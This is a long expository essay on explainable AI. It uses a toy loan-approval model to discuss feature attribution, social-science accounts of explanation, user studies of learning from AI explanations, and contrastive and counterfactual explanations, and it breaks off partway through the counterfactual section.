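# Explanation as knowledge transfer: using social-science findings to explain machine-learning predictions

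## What explaining a prediction means

The field of explainable artificial intelligence develops ways to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of its work concerns single predictions, such as why a bank's software turned down a particular applicant or why a diagnostic program flagged a particular scan. The need is older than the field's name. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a large explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). But MYCIN ran on rules that people had written, so it could print the rules it had applied. Today's prediction models learn their behaviour from data, and often nobody can state their rules.

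Philosophers and social scientists have studied explanation for much longer than computer scientists have. One idea from their work is that an explanation passes knowledge from one party to another. On this view, an explanation of a prediction succeeds when the person who receives it learns something new. Most methods for explaining predictions came into use with little evidence that people learn anything from them.

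### A loan model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It has records of past customers' incomes, their debts, and whether they repaid. These records are the training data. Income and debt are the features, the measured properties that go into the model. A learning algorithm searches for a formula that separates the people who repaid from those who did not. The result is a classifier, a program that assigns each new case to one of a fixed set of classes, in this case "approve" or "reject".

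Suppose the formula is simple. The score is income minus half of debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the bank approves anyone who scores 30 or more. An applicant who earns 40 and owes 30 scores 25, so the bank rejects them. On a chart with income on one axis and debt on the other, the applicants who score exactly 30 lie on a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, with approvals on one side and rejections on the other.

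Anyone can read this model, but a real one may have hundreds of features, millions of interdependent internal values, and a boundary too complex to draw. For such "black boxes", researchers turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a person or a second program explains a prediction after the model has made it, without changing the model. Martens and colleagues find it ironic to address one complicated piece of software by adding another. The most familiar kind of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores each feature's contribution to the prediction.

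Two attribution methods from the 2010s became the default. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation, and they describe the classifier only near this case. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this case among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

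When the formula is as simple as the bank's and income and debt vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average. Suppose the average applicant earns 50 and owes 20, for a score of 40. The rejected applicant scores 15 points lower. Income accounts for 10 of those points (40 minus 50, times 1) and debt for the other 5 (30 minus 20, times minus one half). The complete feature attribution is therefore "income −10, debt −5".

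It depends on a comparison that the applicant never sees. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, ask what a salary's weight in a loan decision is relative to. The classifier cannot process an applicant with no salary, so the comparison needs some other valid salary, and it is unclear which. The choice matters even in the toy model. If the same applicant is compared with someone who earns 42 and owes 20, income's share shrinks to −2 while debt's stays at −5, so the main reason for the rejection switches from income to debt, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

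Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit, a question about the software, from why that person is not creditworthy, a question about their finances. A model can predict well from variables that correlate with creditworthiness but don't affect it, so a correct explanation of the denial may be a wrong explanation of why the person is not creditworthy.

### Three things with one name

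Whether "income −10, debt −5" is an explanation depends on what one means by the word. The computer scientist Tim Miller distinguished three senses in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the social-science literature posted in 2017 and published in 2019. The first is the cognitive process of finding the causes of an event and selecting some of them. Miller identifies this with abductive inference, which is reasoning backwards from a surprising fact to the hypothesis that would best account for it. The second is the product, the answer this process produces. The third is a social process, in which an explainer transfers knowledge to a listener (most papers write "explainee") until the listener has enough information to understand the causes of the event. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo had already distinguished process from product, and Miller added the social process.

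In the loan case, the SHAP calculation takes the place of the cognitive process, and the two numbers are the product. The social process starts only when the applicant reads the numbers, and it fails if they mean nothing to her.

The early methods treated an explanation as a product, something to show the user. Ribeiro and colleagues defined "explaining a prediction" as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. In their leading example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor is supposed to interpret this using their own medical knowledge. Ribeiro and colleagues also required that an explanation suit the user's limits, and they ran experiments with people. Still, a display could meet their definition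 without teaching its reader anything.

Miller argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution, which is not enough to give an explanation because most lay users cannot interpret such a chain, however it is presented. He adds that much of the research concerns attribution, which is often the easiest part because the causes are already in the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a related conclusion. They compare the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP to scientific models like Newtonian mechanics, which work well within a certain range and break down outside it. An engineer who knows the range can use such an approximation to answer her own what-if questions, but a rejected applicant who does not know it may be misled.

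One might object that this is too strict. If the applicant puzzles over her two numbers for a week and then sees what they mean, they seem to have been an explanation all along. An older account, from the philosopher David Lewis, allows for both views. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), he proposed that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner all caused a car crash. Each of these has causes of its own, and the whole history is too large for anyone to know or tell, so every actual explanation gives only part of it. Lewis observed that people use the word "explanation" both for the act of giving information and for the information itself, which might exist without anyone ever conveying it. He also allowed that Sherlock Holmes has explained the clues once he has solved the crime, even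 if he keeps the solution to himself. These uses closely match Miller's three senses, and Lewis saw no need to choose one of them.

Lewis counts information as explanatory even if it doesn't name a cause. When someone asks why a CIA man was present at a dignitary's sudden death and hears that it was coincidence, the answer rules out a plot, which for Lewis is also information about the causal history. By the same reasoning, telling the applicant that her postcode played no part in the decision would explain something about her rejection.

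Lewis also listed seven ways to explain badly, and the list applies well to software. The information may be false, it may be true but too little, or the explainer may have had no good reason to believe it. The listener may already know it, may have had a different question, or may be unable to take it in because it is jumbled or unconvincing. The explanation may also fail to correct a mistaken belief she already had. The first three faults concern the information and its source, but the other four depend on the listener, so even an accurate SHAP output can have all four.

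Lewis concluded that these seven faults are not specific to explanation, since they can also spoil an account of Melbourne's rail and tram network. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, instead make the listener central. They complain that philosophers usually look for the right explanatory relations in the world and treat the conversation around them as a side issue. Their formal theory starts with a speaker and a listener. It derives the familiar marks of a good explanation, such as simplicity, from the conversation and the assumption that "because" conveys some relation of dependence, typically a causal one.

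Suppose Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she answers that she was just in Rome. Her answer is good if Bob can infer that it was sunny there, but poor if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, and it may be poor if he already knew about the trip. Harding and colleagues still hold that an explanation must do more than make the listener less puzzled. Learning that a man takes birth control pills might make it less surprising that he has not become pregnant, but it does not explain it, because the pills played no causal role. For anyone who builds explanation software, the disagreement with Lewis therefore matters less than it first appears. Both sides hold that the information has to be about causes and that the listener's prior knowledge affects how well an explanation works. They differ over whether the role of prior knowledge belongs to the theory of explanation or to a general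 account of how to tell people things.

### How the idea reached machine learning

Little of this thinking had reached the people writing explanation software. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that researchers in the field were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help someone who does not. They described this as the inmates running the asylum, an image they took from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had blamed bad software on programmers who design for themselves.

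Their evidence was slight, and they called it merely illustrative. They went through the 23 items on the reading list of a 2017 workshop and judged 17 to be on topic. Of those 17, eleven cited no relevant social-science research on explanation, one built on such research, and four reported tests of their explanations using data from people. They singled out the LIME paper for praise because, although it drew on no social science, its creators had developed their own understanding of what users need through a series of experiments.

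Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made a far larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched a publication database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used the search's phrases for human evaluation in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those reported a study with people, 0.7% of the total. That figure is best read as a minimum, because the search missed papers that described their tests with people in other words, and it left out workshop papers. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five involved actual users. (They wrongly state that none of the papers in the 2017 scan had any empirical testing.) The true share is uncertain, but on either count most explanation methods are published without anyone checking whether they explain anything to people.

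Miller's survey was the constructive half of the complaint. He went through more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew out four findings that he thought most AI researchers did not know:

1. Explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of some other thing.
2. Explanations are selected: people pick one or two causes out of a very large number, with certain biases, and treat those as the explanation.
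3. Causes matter more than probabilities: a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless a causal explanation of that generalisation comes with it.
4. Explanations are social: they transfer knowledge in a conversation or other interaction, and the explainer fits them to what he or she believes the listener believes.

The survey quickly influenced the field. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) says it arguably reshaped the field by turning attention to the people who receive explanations. Papers such as *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) still start from it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller repeated the list with slightly different labels (contrastive, selected, interactive and causal) and maintained that all four properties still apply, although he was by then proposing a different style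 of decision support.

Miller's influential survey covers everyday explanation, in which one person tells another why a particular thing happened. It touches only briefly on general scientific explanation and leaves out non-causal explanation. Miller chose which of the publications he read to include, based on their currency and relevance, and he does not tally the studies for and against each finding.

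Applying findings about people to machines requires a further claim. Miller supports it with an argument from the researchers Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the same kind of explanation as they do for human behaviour. This is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about users, who may not expect the same of a credit-scoring form as of a talking robot. Miller writes that adopting this work is "not a straightforward step", that the models will need refining and extending, and that they will have no place in some applications. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had also held that an algorithm built on social-science findings must eventually be tested with people.

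Some listeners need the full list of causes instead. *Human-friendly Explanations*, a textbook chapter that condenses the survey for practitioners, makes exceptions to its advice for those who are legally required to name every factor in a decision and those who are debugging a model.

The testing is still going on. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on programmed beliefs, desires and intentions, examines whether people prefer contrastive explanations and, separately, whether such explanations work, because people may prefer the less effective kind. "Work" can mean several things. *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (2026) points out that if an explanation transfers knowledge, then using one is a learning activity. Yet researchers' goals in the field range from trustworthiness to regulatory compliance and seldom mention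 learning.

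## What a person must gain for knowledge to have been passed on

Knowledge transfer occurs when an explanation changes what the listener knows and can do without further help. Suppose the bank sends its rejected applicant a letter explaining the decision. If she already knew the formula, even a clear letter teaches her nothing. If a cousin who works at the bank tells her the formula, she has learned it, but not from the letter. If she wrongly concludes from the letter that her postcode caused the rejection, she has gained a belief but no knowledge. A loan officer who makes better decisions only while the program's advice is on his screen may have learned nothing he can use without it.

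Some cases are less clear. The applicant who needs a week to make sense of "income −10, debt −5" has done most of the work herself, but this still counts as transfer because she would not have reached that understanding without the numbers. Another applicant can recite the numbers but doesn't understand what they mean. Strictly speaking, she has learned a fact, which is a small gain, though she can do almost nothing with it. Transfer comes in degrees, so saying that an explanation "worked" means little without saying what the listener gained.

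### Learning about the model and learning from it

From an explained prediction, a person can learn how the model behaves and when it errs. They can also learn something the model has captured about the task or the world.

Suppose the bank gives Maria, a loan officer, the whole formula: income minus half of debt, with approval at 30. She can now predict the program's decision on any applicant. But the bank's records date from before the town's main employer closed, and income no longer predicts repayment well, so nothing she has learned from the formula helps her pick out good borrowers today. Tom works in another town, where the old patterns still hold. He has never seen the formula, but he has learned from a year of explained cases that heavy debt ruins people even on good salaries, and he now judges applicants better on his own. He still can't say how the program will treat a borderline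 applicant, or which applicants it gets wrong.

A rejected applicant mostly needs to learn about the model, because it determines whether she gets the loan. A trainee who will one day assess loans alone needs to learn from the model how to assess them. An officer who must decide when to overrule the model needs both kinds of knowledge.

A design that helps people learn a task may not help them learn about the AI advising them. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025), 288 people predicted house prices with advice from machine-learning models. When participants could see the model's rules, and especially when the rules were sparse, they made better predictions on their own afterwards. Black-box models, and visible models with more complex rules, instead helped people weigh the advice, because participants were less inclined to discount it wrongly. Participants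 who were already good at the task did best with a black box. Jiang and colleagues call this improved weighting "learning about AI", but it is a limited form of such learning, because a person can rightly come to give a good adviser more weight while knowing nothing about where that adviser goes wrong.

### Better answers while the AI is present

People often do better with an AI's help, but that doesn't show that they have learned anything. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why. In it, 100 university students each received ten hard visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a grid of figures with one panel missing, and the students picked the missing panel from eight options.

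The researchers split the students at random into five groups of 20. One group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer. The other three saw the answer plus either a written explanation from a language model, a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the prediction, or the probability the model gave to each option. They chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten in every group that had its help.

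Students who worked alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI support scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them, so the explanations added no detectable gain. A student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%, so copying could account for nearly all of the improvement over working alone. Students with written explanations accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the differences in error correction fell just short of significance.

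With only 20 people per group and no advance calculation of how many they needed, Cohen and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit. Their separate, even smaller study had a similar result. In it, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. The explanations made students more confident without improving their accuracy, which went from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and then to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

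Verbal problems gave a different result. On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, 80 students again had help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's written explanations got 72.5%. The second group scored well above the 60% they would have got by copying the AI, and they corrected nearly half of its mistakes. The two experiments differed in model and explanation style as well as task, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain.

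Even the LSAT result does not establish transfer, because none of the three studies afterwards tested students on new problems without the AI. A student who had learned to reason better would score the same as one who read each explanation carefully and then forgot it.

### Testing for a gain

A researcher can test whether someone has learned about a model by using forward simulation, which means showing the person new inputs without the outputs and asking what the model will do. A model's simulatability is how well people can do this on new or altered inputs. For the bank's program, a good test item is an applicant who earns 60 and owes 50. Someone who has learned only that debt counts against applicants may expect a rejection, but the score is 35 and the program approves the applicant.

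A high score on such a test can mislead. If the bank rejects nine applicants in ten, a person who always answers "reject" will be right 90% of the time. A person who knows lending well can also predict an accurate program by judging the applicants herself, without having learned anything about the program. Cases the program gets wrong are the best test of whether she has learned how it behaves. The explanation must also be hidden during the test, since "income −10, debt −5" nearly reveals the rejection.

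In counterfactual simulation, the researcher takes a case whose output the person knows, changes the input, and asks for the new output. Our applicant earned 40, owed 30, and was rejected. If she had owed 20, her score would have been exactly 30, and the program would have approved her. She cannot work this out from "income −10, debt −5", because she can learn from those numbers that she is 15 points below the average applicant, but not that the cut-off is only 10 points below. A complete and accurate feature attribution can thus leave a person unable to answer the question she cares about most.

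This test has limits too. With two possible outputs, a guess is right half the time. The question also concerns a change to the model's input, whereas a change in someone's life can affect several inputs at once. If the applicant clears her debt by selling the van she drives for work, her income will fall as well. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez criticizes many methods that generate what-if statements for treating the inputs as causally independent, so that they show people how to change the output but not why it changes.

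Páez also reports an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) that separately measured how well participants could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and how well they could predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, what-if statements alone improved neither ability. Rule-based explanations helped participants identify the deciding factor but did not help them predict new advice. So a person may be able to name the reason for one decision without being able to predict the next one.

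To measure what people learn from the model, which neither kind of simulation does, a researcher has to test them on the task itself, without the AI, before and after they see the explanations, using fresh cases each time. Maria would show no improvement on this test, although she knows the program thoroughly. If the program is wrong about something, a person who learns carefully from its explanations may even do worse afterwards. People also improve with practice alone, so a higher score on the second test is weak evidence that the explanations helped unless a comparison group practised without them.

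Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, built such a comparison into a definition in 1988. He held that an intelligent machine should be able to pass knowledge to people as well as outperform them, as *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) recounts. He proposed three grades of machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, set out as follows:

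- **Weak:** the machine's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the machine also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form, for example as written rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** the machine also teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than people do after studying the data alone.

Most modern machine learning aims only at the weak grade. In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to show that any system met the ultra-strong grade, and they blamed the lack of a way to measure comprehension. They measure it by how accurately people classify new, randomly chosen cases "after brief study and without further sight" of the rule. Let *R* be the average accuracy of people who have studied the machine's rule, and *E* the average accuracy of people who have studied only the examples from which the machine learned it. Michie's condition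 is *R* > *E*, and *R* − *E* is a reasonable estimate of how much studying the rule helped. The difference can be negative. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Lun Ai and colleagues (2020) found that people given some machine-learned theories did worse than people who learned without them.

When the machine's rule is exactly right, predicting its output is the same as getting the right answer, so Michie's test covers both learning about the model and learning from it. But for every applicant the bank's program misjudges, a person who correctly predicts the program's decision gets the wrong answer.

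A person can also apply a definition accurately without recognising the concept it defines. Muggleton and colleagues give the example of a small program that defines a relation called *p*, which holds between two people if one is a parent of somebody who is a parent of the other. Told that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, a patient reader can match up the symbols and correctly answer that *p* holds between John and Harry without noticing that *p* means "grandparent". Muggleton and colleagues therefore separately measure how often people can give an unnamed concept its everyday name.

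### Whether understanding can be passed on

A person who applies a rule correctly but has no idea what it is about seems to lack understanding. Several philosophers hold that no explainer can pass on understanding. In one of their examples, from Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down because he has no conception of how wiring could start a fire.

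Alison Hills has given the most detailed version of this view. As Kenneth Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, reports it, she links understanding why something happened to six abilities. One can follow somebody else's explanation of it and explain it in one's own words. One can get from the reason to the outcome and from the outcome to the reason, and do both again in cases that are similar but not identical. Allan Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, reconstructs the argument built on such abilities, which runs roughly like this:

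1. Understanding why something happened consists, at least partly, in having certain intellectual abilities.
2. Nobody can acquire an ability merely by accepting what someone else says. For Hills, the abilities in question come from practice.
3. Therefore nobody can acquire understanding merely by accepting what someone else says.
4. Knowing a fact does not consist in having an ability, and people acquire such knowledge from others all the time. A tourist who asks a stranger the way to a tower can come to know where it is.
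5. Therefore testimony can pass on knowledge of facts but not understanding.

A teacher can still help, on this view, by supplying the materials and the right conditions. The student has to do the rest.

Boyd replies that the argument relies on difficult examples. Some things are easy for anyone to understand, and others are easy for a particular person because of what she already knows. In such cases, taking in the words is enough to start whatever mental work understanding requires. For example, a lifelong baseball fan who hears that the pitcher walked a batter on purpose because the next batter is weak can understand the explanation without practising.

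Hazlett attacks the premises more directly. He thinks the abilities are a result of understanding, not a part of it. On his view, people can explain climate change because they understand it. If so, the first premise is false. He also doubts that abilities always need practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test how well done a steak is by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb, which changes as the thumb touches different fingers. Someone who hears this can do the test on the first try.

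Boyd's reply seems right within limits, and it suggests that the bank's toy formula and a real black box need different treatment. An applicant who hears "income minus half of debt, and you need 30" immediately gains most of Hills's abilities, at least for the program's decisions. She can predict her own result and her neighbour's, and say what led to each. No sentence can give her these abilities for a network with millions of interdependent values, and there Hills's pessimism is closer to the truth. The list of abilities is useful whichever side is right, because researchers can test each one. The experiment by van der Waa and colleagues did something close to this, and participants gained one ability without another.

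Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should make understanding its goal. Someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming, but may have no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. Answering such questions takes some grasp of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding a single decision likewise takes some grasp of the model that made it.

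Páez gives two further reasons. First, doctors and parole officers will never become computer scientists, so a good account of a model has to suit what they know and need. Second, philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true, which Páez thinks is impossible for a black box, but people can gain understanding from simplifications, just as a subway map helps them find their way even though it distorts distances. Páez counts the likeness between approximations and scientific models in the approximations' favor, whereas Mittelstadt and colleagues treated it as a reason for caution.

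Páez is more persuasive about the goal than about truth. His later chapter ties understanding to successful use, including the ability to answer what-if questions, but doubts that the answers have to be true, partly because nobody can verify many of them. That worry is fair for questions about the climate but much weaker for the bank's program, because anyone with access can enter the altered application and see the result. A simplified picture of the program may well be false in its details, but the predictions people draw from it are still right or wrong.

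Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach, in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, object to the transfer idea itself. They want the field to aim at "human understanding and not just transfer of knowledge". A student can memorise a textbook, pass the exam, and then fail at a related problem. Sokol and Flach also consider it insufficient to simulate a model correctly, since a person may reproduce each step without understanding any of it. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparent information about a model, in the light of the listener's background knowledge. A diagram of a small decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can meet this definition for someone who knows how to read it. Lay people may not, and the paper cites evidence that they wrongly assume the top question is the most important. A diagram of a huge tree is just as transparent,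 but few people can reason about it.

The objection holds if transfer means only delivering facts. It is much weaker if transfer also includes what the listener can do without help, because by that definition, too, knowledge has not been passed on to the student who fails at the related problem. Sokol and Flach themselves suggest checking understanding by questioning people, much as schools do, and the answers would reveal a gain in knowledge and ability. The remaining disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means.

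The word "transfer" is somewhat misleading because it suggests that the explainer has knowledge and the listener receives it, perhaps passively. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people who learn from testimony learn from the speaker's words, not the speaker's state of mind, a view Boyd finds convincing. On her account, a program such as SHAP can be a source of knowledge even if it knows nothing. The same output can also teach different people different things. Suppose a loan applicant's result is explained as "income −10, debt −5". An analyst who knows that the formula is a simple weighted sum and that the cut-off lies 10 points below the average score can tell that the applicant missed by 5 points and would have got the loan with an average debt. The applicant cannot tell this from the two numbers alone.

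## Contrast: why this prediction and not another

The numbers "income −10, debt −5" compare the rejected applicant with an average applicant, but she did not ask for that comparison. She may want to know why the bank rejected her when she expected a loan, or why it rejected her and approved her neighbour. In the literature on explanation, the outcome that occurred is called the "fact", and the alternative the questioner has in mind is called the "foil". A contrastive explanation explains why the fact occurred rather than the foil, and cites only the differences between them.

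Suppose the neighbour earns 40, as she does, but owes only 10. His score is 35, so the bank approves him. Since their incomes are equal, the difference in debt explains why the bank rejected her and not him. Now suppose she compares herself with a colleague who owes 30, as she does, but earns 50. The colleague also scores 35, but this time the difference in income is the explanation. The right explanation depends on whom she compares herself with, even though the program and her application stay the same. The feature attribution gives her the same two numbers for both comparisons.

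People often leave the foil unstated, and an explainer who guesses it wrong will answer a different question. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) opens with the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "because that's where the money is". The questioner wondered why Sutton robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places.

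### The Difference Condition

Every event has many causes, yet people largely agree on which one to call the explanation. In 1988, the philosopher Germund Hesslow used contrast to account for this agreement. He proposed that when people explain why an object has some property, they are always explaining a difference between that object and a set of reference objects that lack the property. The causes that explain are those that account for the difference. Suppose a barn burns down after somebody drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The fire needed both oxygen and the cigarette, but other barns also contain oxygen and have not burned, so the cigarette explains the difference. Someone who compared the barn with a nitrogen-filled silo, where a lit cigarette had also fallen, would cite the oxygen.

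Peter Lipton gave the idea its best-known form in 1990. Under his Difference Condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" must name a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events that ended without Q. *Making a Difference* illustrates this with paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If both men had syphilis, it does not explain the contrast, even though it caused Smith's paresis.

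Miller provides a convenient case for trying this out on a machine. He imagines a program that sorts images of arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) by a few visible features:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

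Suppose the program labels an image "fly" and an entomologist expected "beetle". A complete explanation of why the program chose "fly" rather than "beetle" is that the creature has five eyes and a beetle has two. Its six legs also contributed to the label, but they cannot explain this choice because a beetle has six legs too. The same is true of its two wings, its compound eyes and its lack of a stinger. If the entomologist had expected a bee, the explanation would be that the creature has two wings instead of four and no stinger. The number of eyes would not help, because a bee also has five.

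Lewis had offered a different rule, that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. In his example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. His wish to be among good friends does not explain the choice, because he had friends in both places and the wish would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford.

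Lipton objects that this rule is too permissive. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice. The same problem arises with the bank's program. The applicant's income of 40 helped to cause her rejection and could not have caused her neighbour to be rejected, so Lewis's rule allows the bank to cite it when she asks why it rejected her and not him. This would be a bad answer because the neighbour has the same income, and Lipton's condition rules it out.

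Lipton admits that his condition is too simple. It leaves unclear which absences count as "corresponding". Cambridge, for example, did not invite Lewis either, but this has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lavelle and Botterill (2013), in *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, argue that an apparently trivial amendment to the condition helps settle which absences belong in an explanation. Lipton also leaves open what to do when some differences favour one outcome and some favour the other.

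Another gap matters more for machine learning. The condition works best with two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. It is harder to apply when someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer and its mercury only rose. Most questions about a prediction are like the thermometer question. The entomologist has one image with one label, and no second creature to compare it with. The answer "five eyes rather than two" was available only because the table describes a typical beetle. Nobody has such a table for a network that works on raw pixels, so an explanation method has to find or construct a substitute.

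Computer scientists are still turning the idea into formal definitions. *Why this and not that?* (2025) gives a logical framework for questions of the form "Why P, but not Q?", partly inspired by Lipton. Its definitions favour pairs of explanations that are as similar as possible, and they put whatever the two have in common into a shared formula. In the insect example, the shared formula would contain the legs, wings, compound eyes and missing stinger, leaving only the eye counts outside it.

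### From how people ask to how machines should answer

Miller's argument for contrastive software starts from the observation that people mostly ask "why?" when something violates their expectations. The foil is then what they expected. A good answer only has to cover the difference between the fact and the foil, so it is shorter than a full list of causes, and the explainer can give it without knowing all of them. The foil also shows which part of the model the questioner does not understand. If people ask for explanations this way and find such answers more intuitive, programs that explain themselves to people should answer this way too. Miller adds that printing one complete explanation of the fact beside another of the foil is not enough, because the listener would still have to find the difference.

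The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. As Miller reports, they think that some people ask about a plain fact because they are curious how it fits into the world, and that a good answer then traces an unbroken chain of causes. They divide the remaining questions into three types. For example, an applicant may ask a bank why it rejected her rather than approving her, why it rejected her but approved her neighbour, or why it rejected her this year after approving her last year.

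Mittelstadt and colleagues report a more general objection from David-Hillel Ruben. He doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and he thinks that even if they were, traditional theories of explanation could handle the contrast. Focusing on contrast would then be interesting but unnecessary. For example, a traditional theory might treat "why fly rather than beetle?" as a request to explain the fact that the program chose "fly" and did not choose "beetle".

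This works only if the theory can also drop the causes that the fact and the foil share. Lipton considers a model that keeps them, in which we first explain the fact and then point out that it rules out the foil. The program can choose only one label, so on that model the fly's whole row in the table would explain both why the label was not "beetle" and why it was not "bee". A traditional theory that drops the shared causes will give the same answer as Lipton's. So even if Ruben is right about the philosophy, his argument need not give software designers a reason to mention the six legs. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave the dispute open and recommend contrastive explanations anyway, partly because these are easier to produce than complete ones.

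The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the explanations people ask for are the ones that help them learn. An answer that cites only the difference deliberately leaves out most of what the model uses. A student who hears "five eyes rather than two" can tell flies from beetles, but she still cannot tell flies from bees, and a complete list of the fly's features might have taught her more. But she might not have read the complete list, or might have forgotten most of it. Only experiments can show which kind of answer teaches more.

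### Counterfactual explanations

Researchers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes for the same case, whereas a counterfactual one describes a change to the case. Suppose a program recommends swimming rather than running to a man with bad knees. A contrastive explanation would be "Swimming is easier on the knees than running", and a counterfactual one would be "If your knees were healthy, the program would have recommended running."

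Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, observe that the distinction blurs when there are only two classes. If the only alternative to "rejected" is "approved", any change that removes the rejection also produces the foil. "You scored 25 and needed 30, which you would have reached with an income of 45" answers both "why rejected rather than approved?" and "what would have got me the loan?" With four kinds of arthropod, there are three alternatives to "fly". The smallest change that stops the program from choosing "fly" might lead it to choose "bee" when the questioner was thinking of a beetle.

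The best-known counterfactual method comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They were writing about European data-protection law and wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In their example, a bank tells a customer that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. The bank can say this without revealing how its model works.

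To find such a statement, a computer searches for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output. Let *x* be the original case, *c* a candidate for the altered case, *f*(*c*) the model's output for that candidate, *T* the target output, and *d*(*c*, *x*) a measure of the distance between the two cases. The method looks for the *c* that solves

min over *c*, max over *λ*:  *λ*(*f*(*c*) − *T*)² + *d*(*c*, *x*)

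The first term measures how far the candidate's output is from the target, weighted by *λ*. If a candidate misses the target, a large enough *λ* makes its total arbitrarily large, which rules it out. The first term is zero for candidates that reach the target, so only the distance matters among them, and the solution is the closest case that reaches the target.

For the rejected applicant, *x* is an income of 40 with a debt of 30, and the target is a score of 30. The answer depends on how one measures distance:

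- If distance is the sum of the changes, the closest approved case has an income of 45 and the same debt, at a distance of 5.
- If distance is a straight line on the chart of income against debt, the closest case has an income of 44 and a debt of 28, at a distance of about 4.5.
- If each change is divided by how much that feature usually varies, and debts vary three times as much as incomes, it is easiest to leave income alone and cut the debt to 20.

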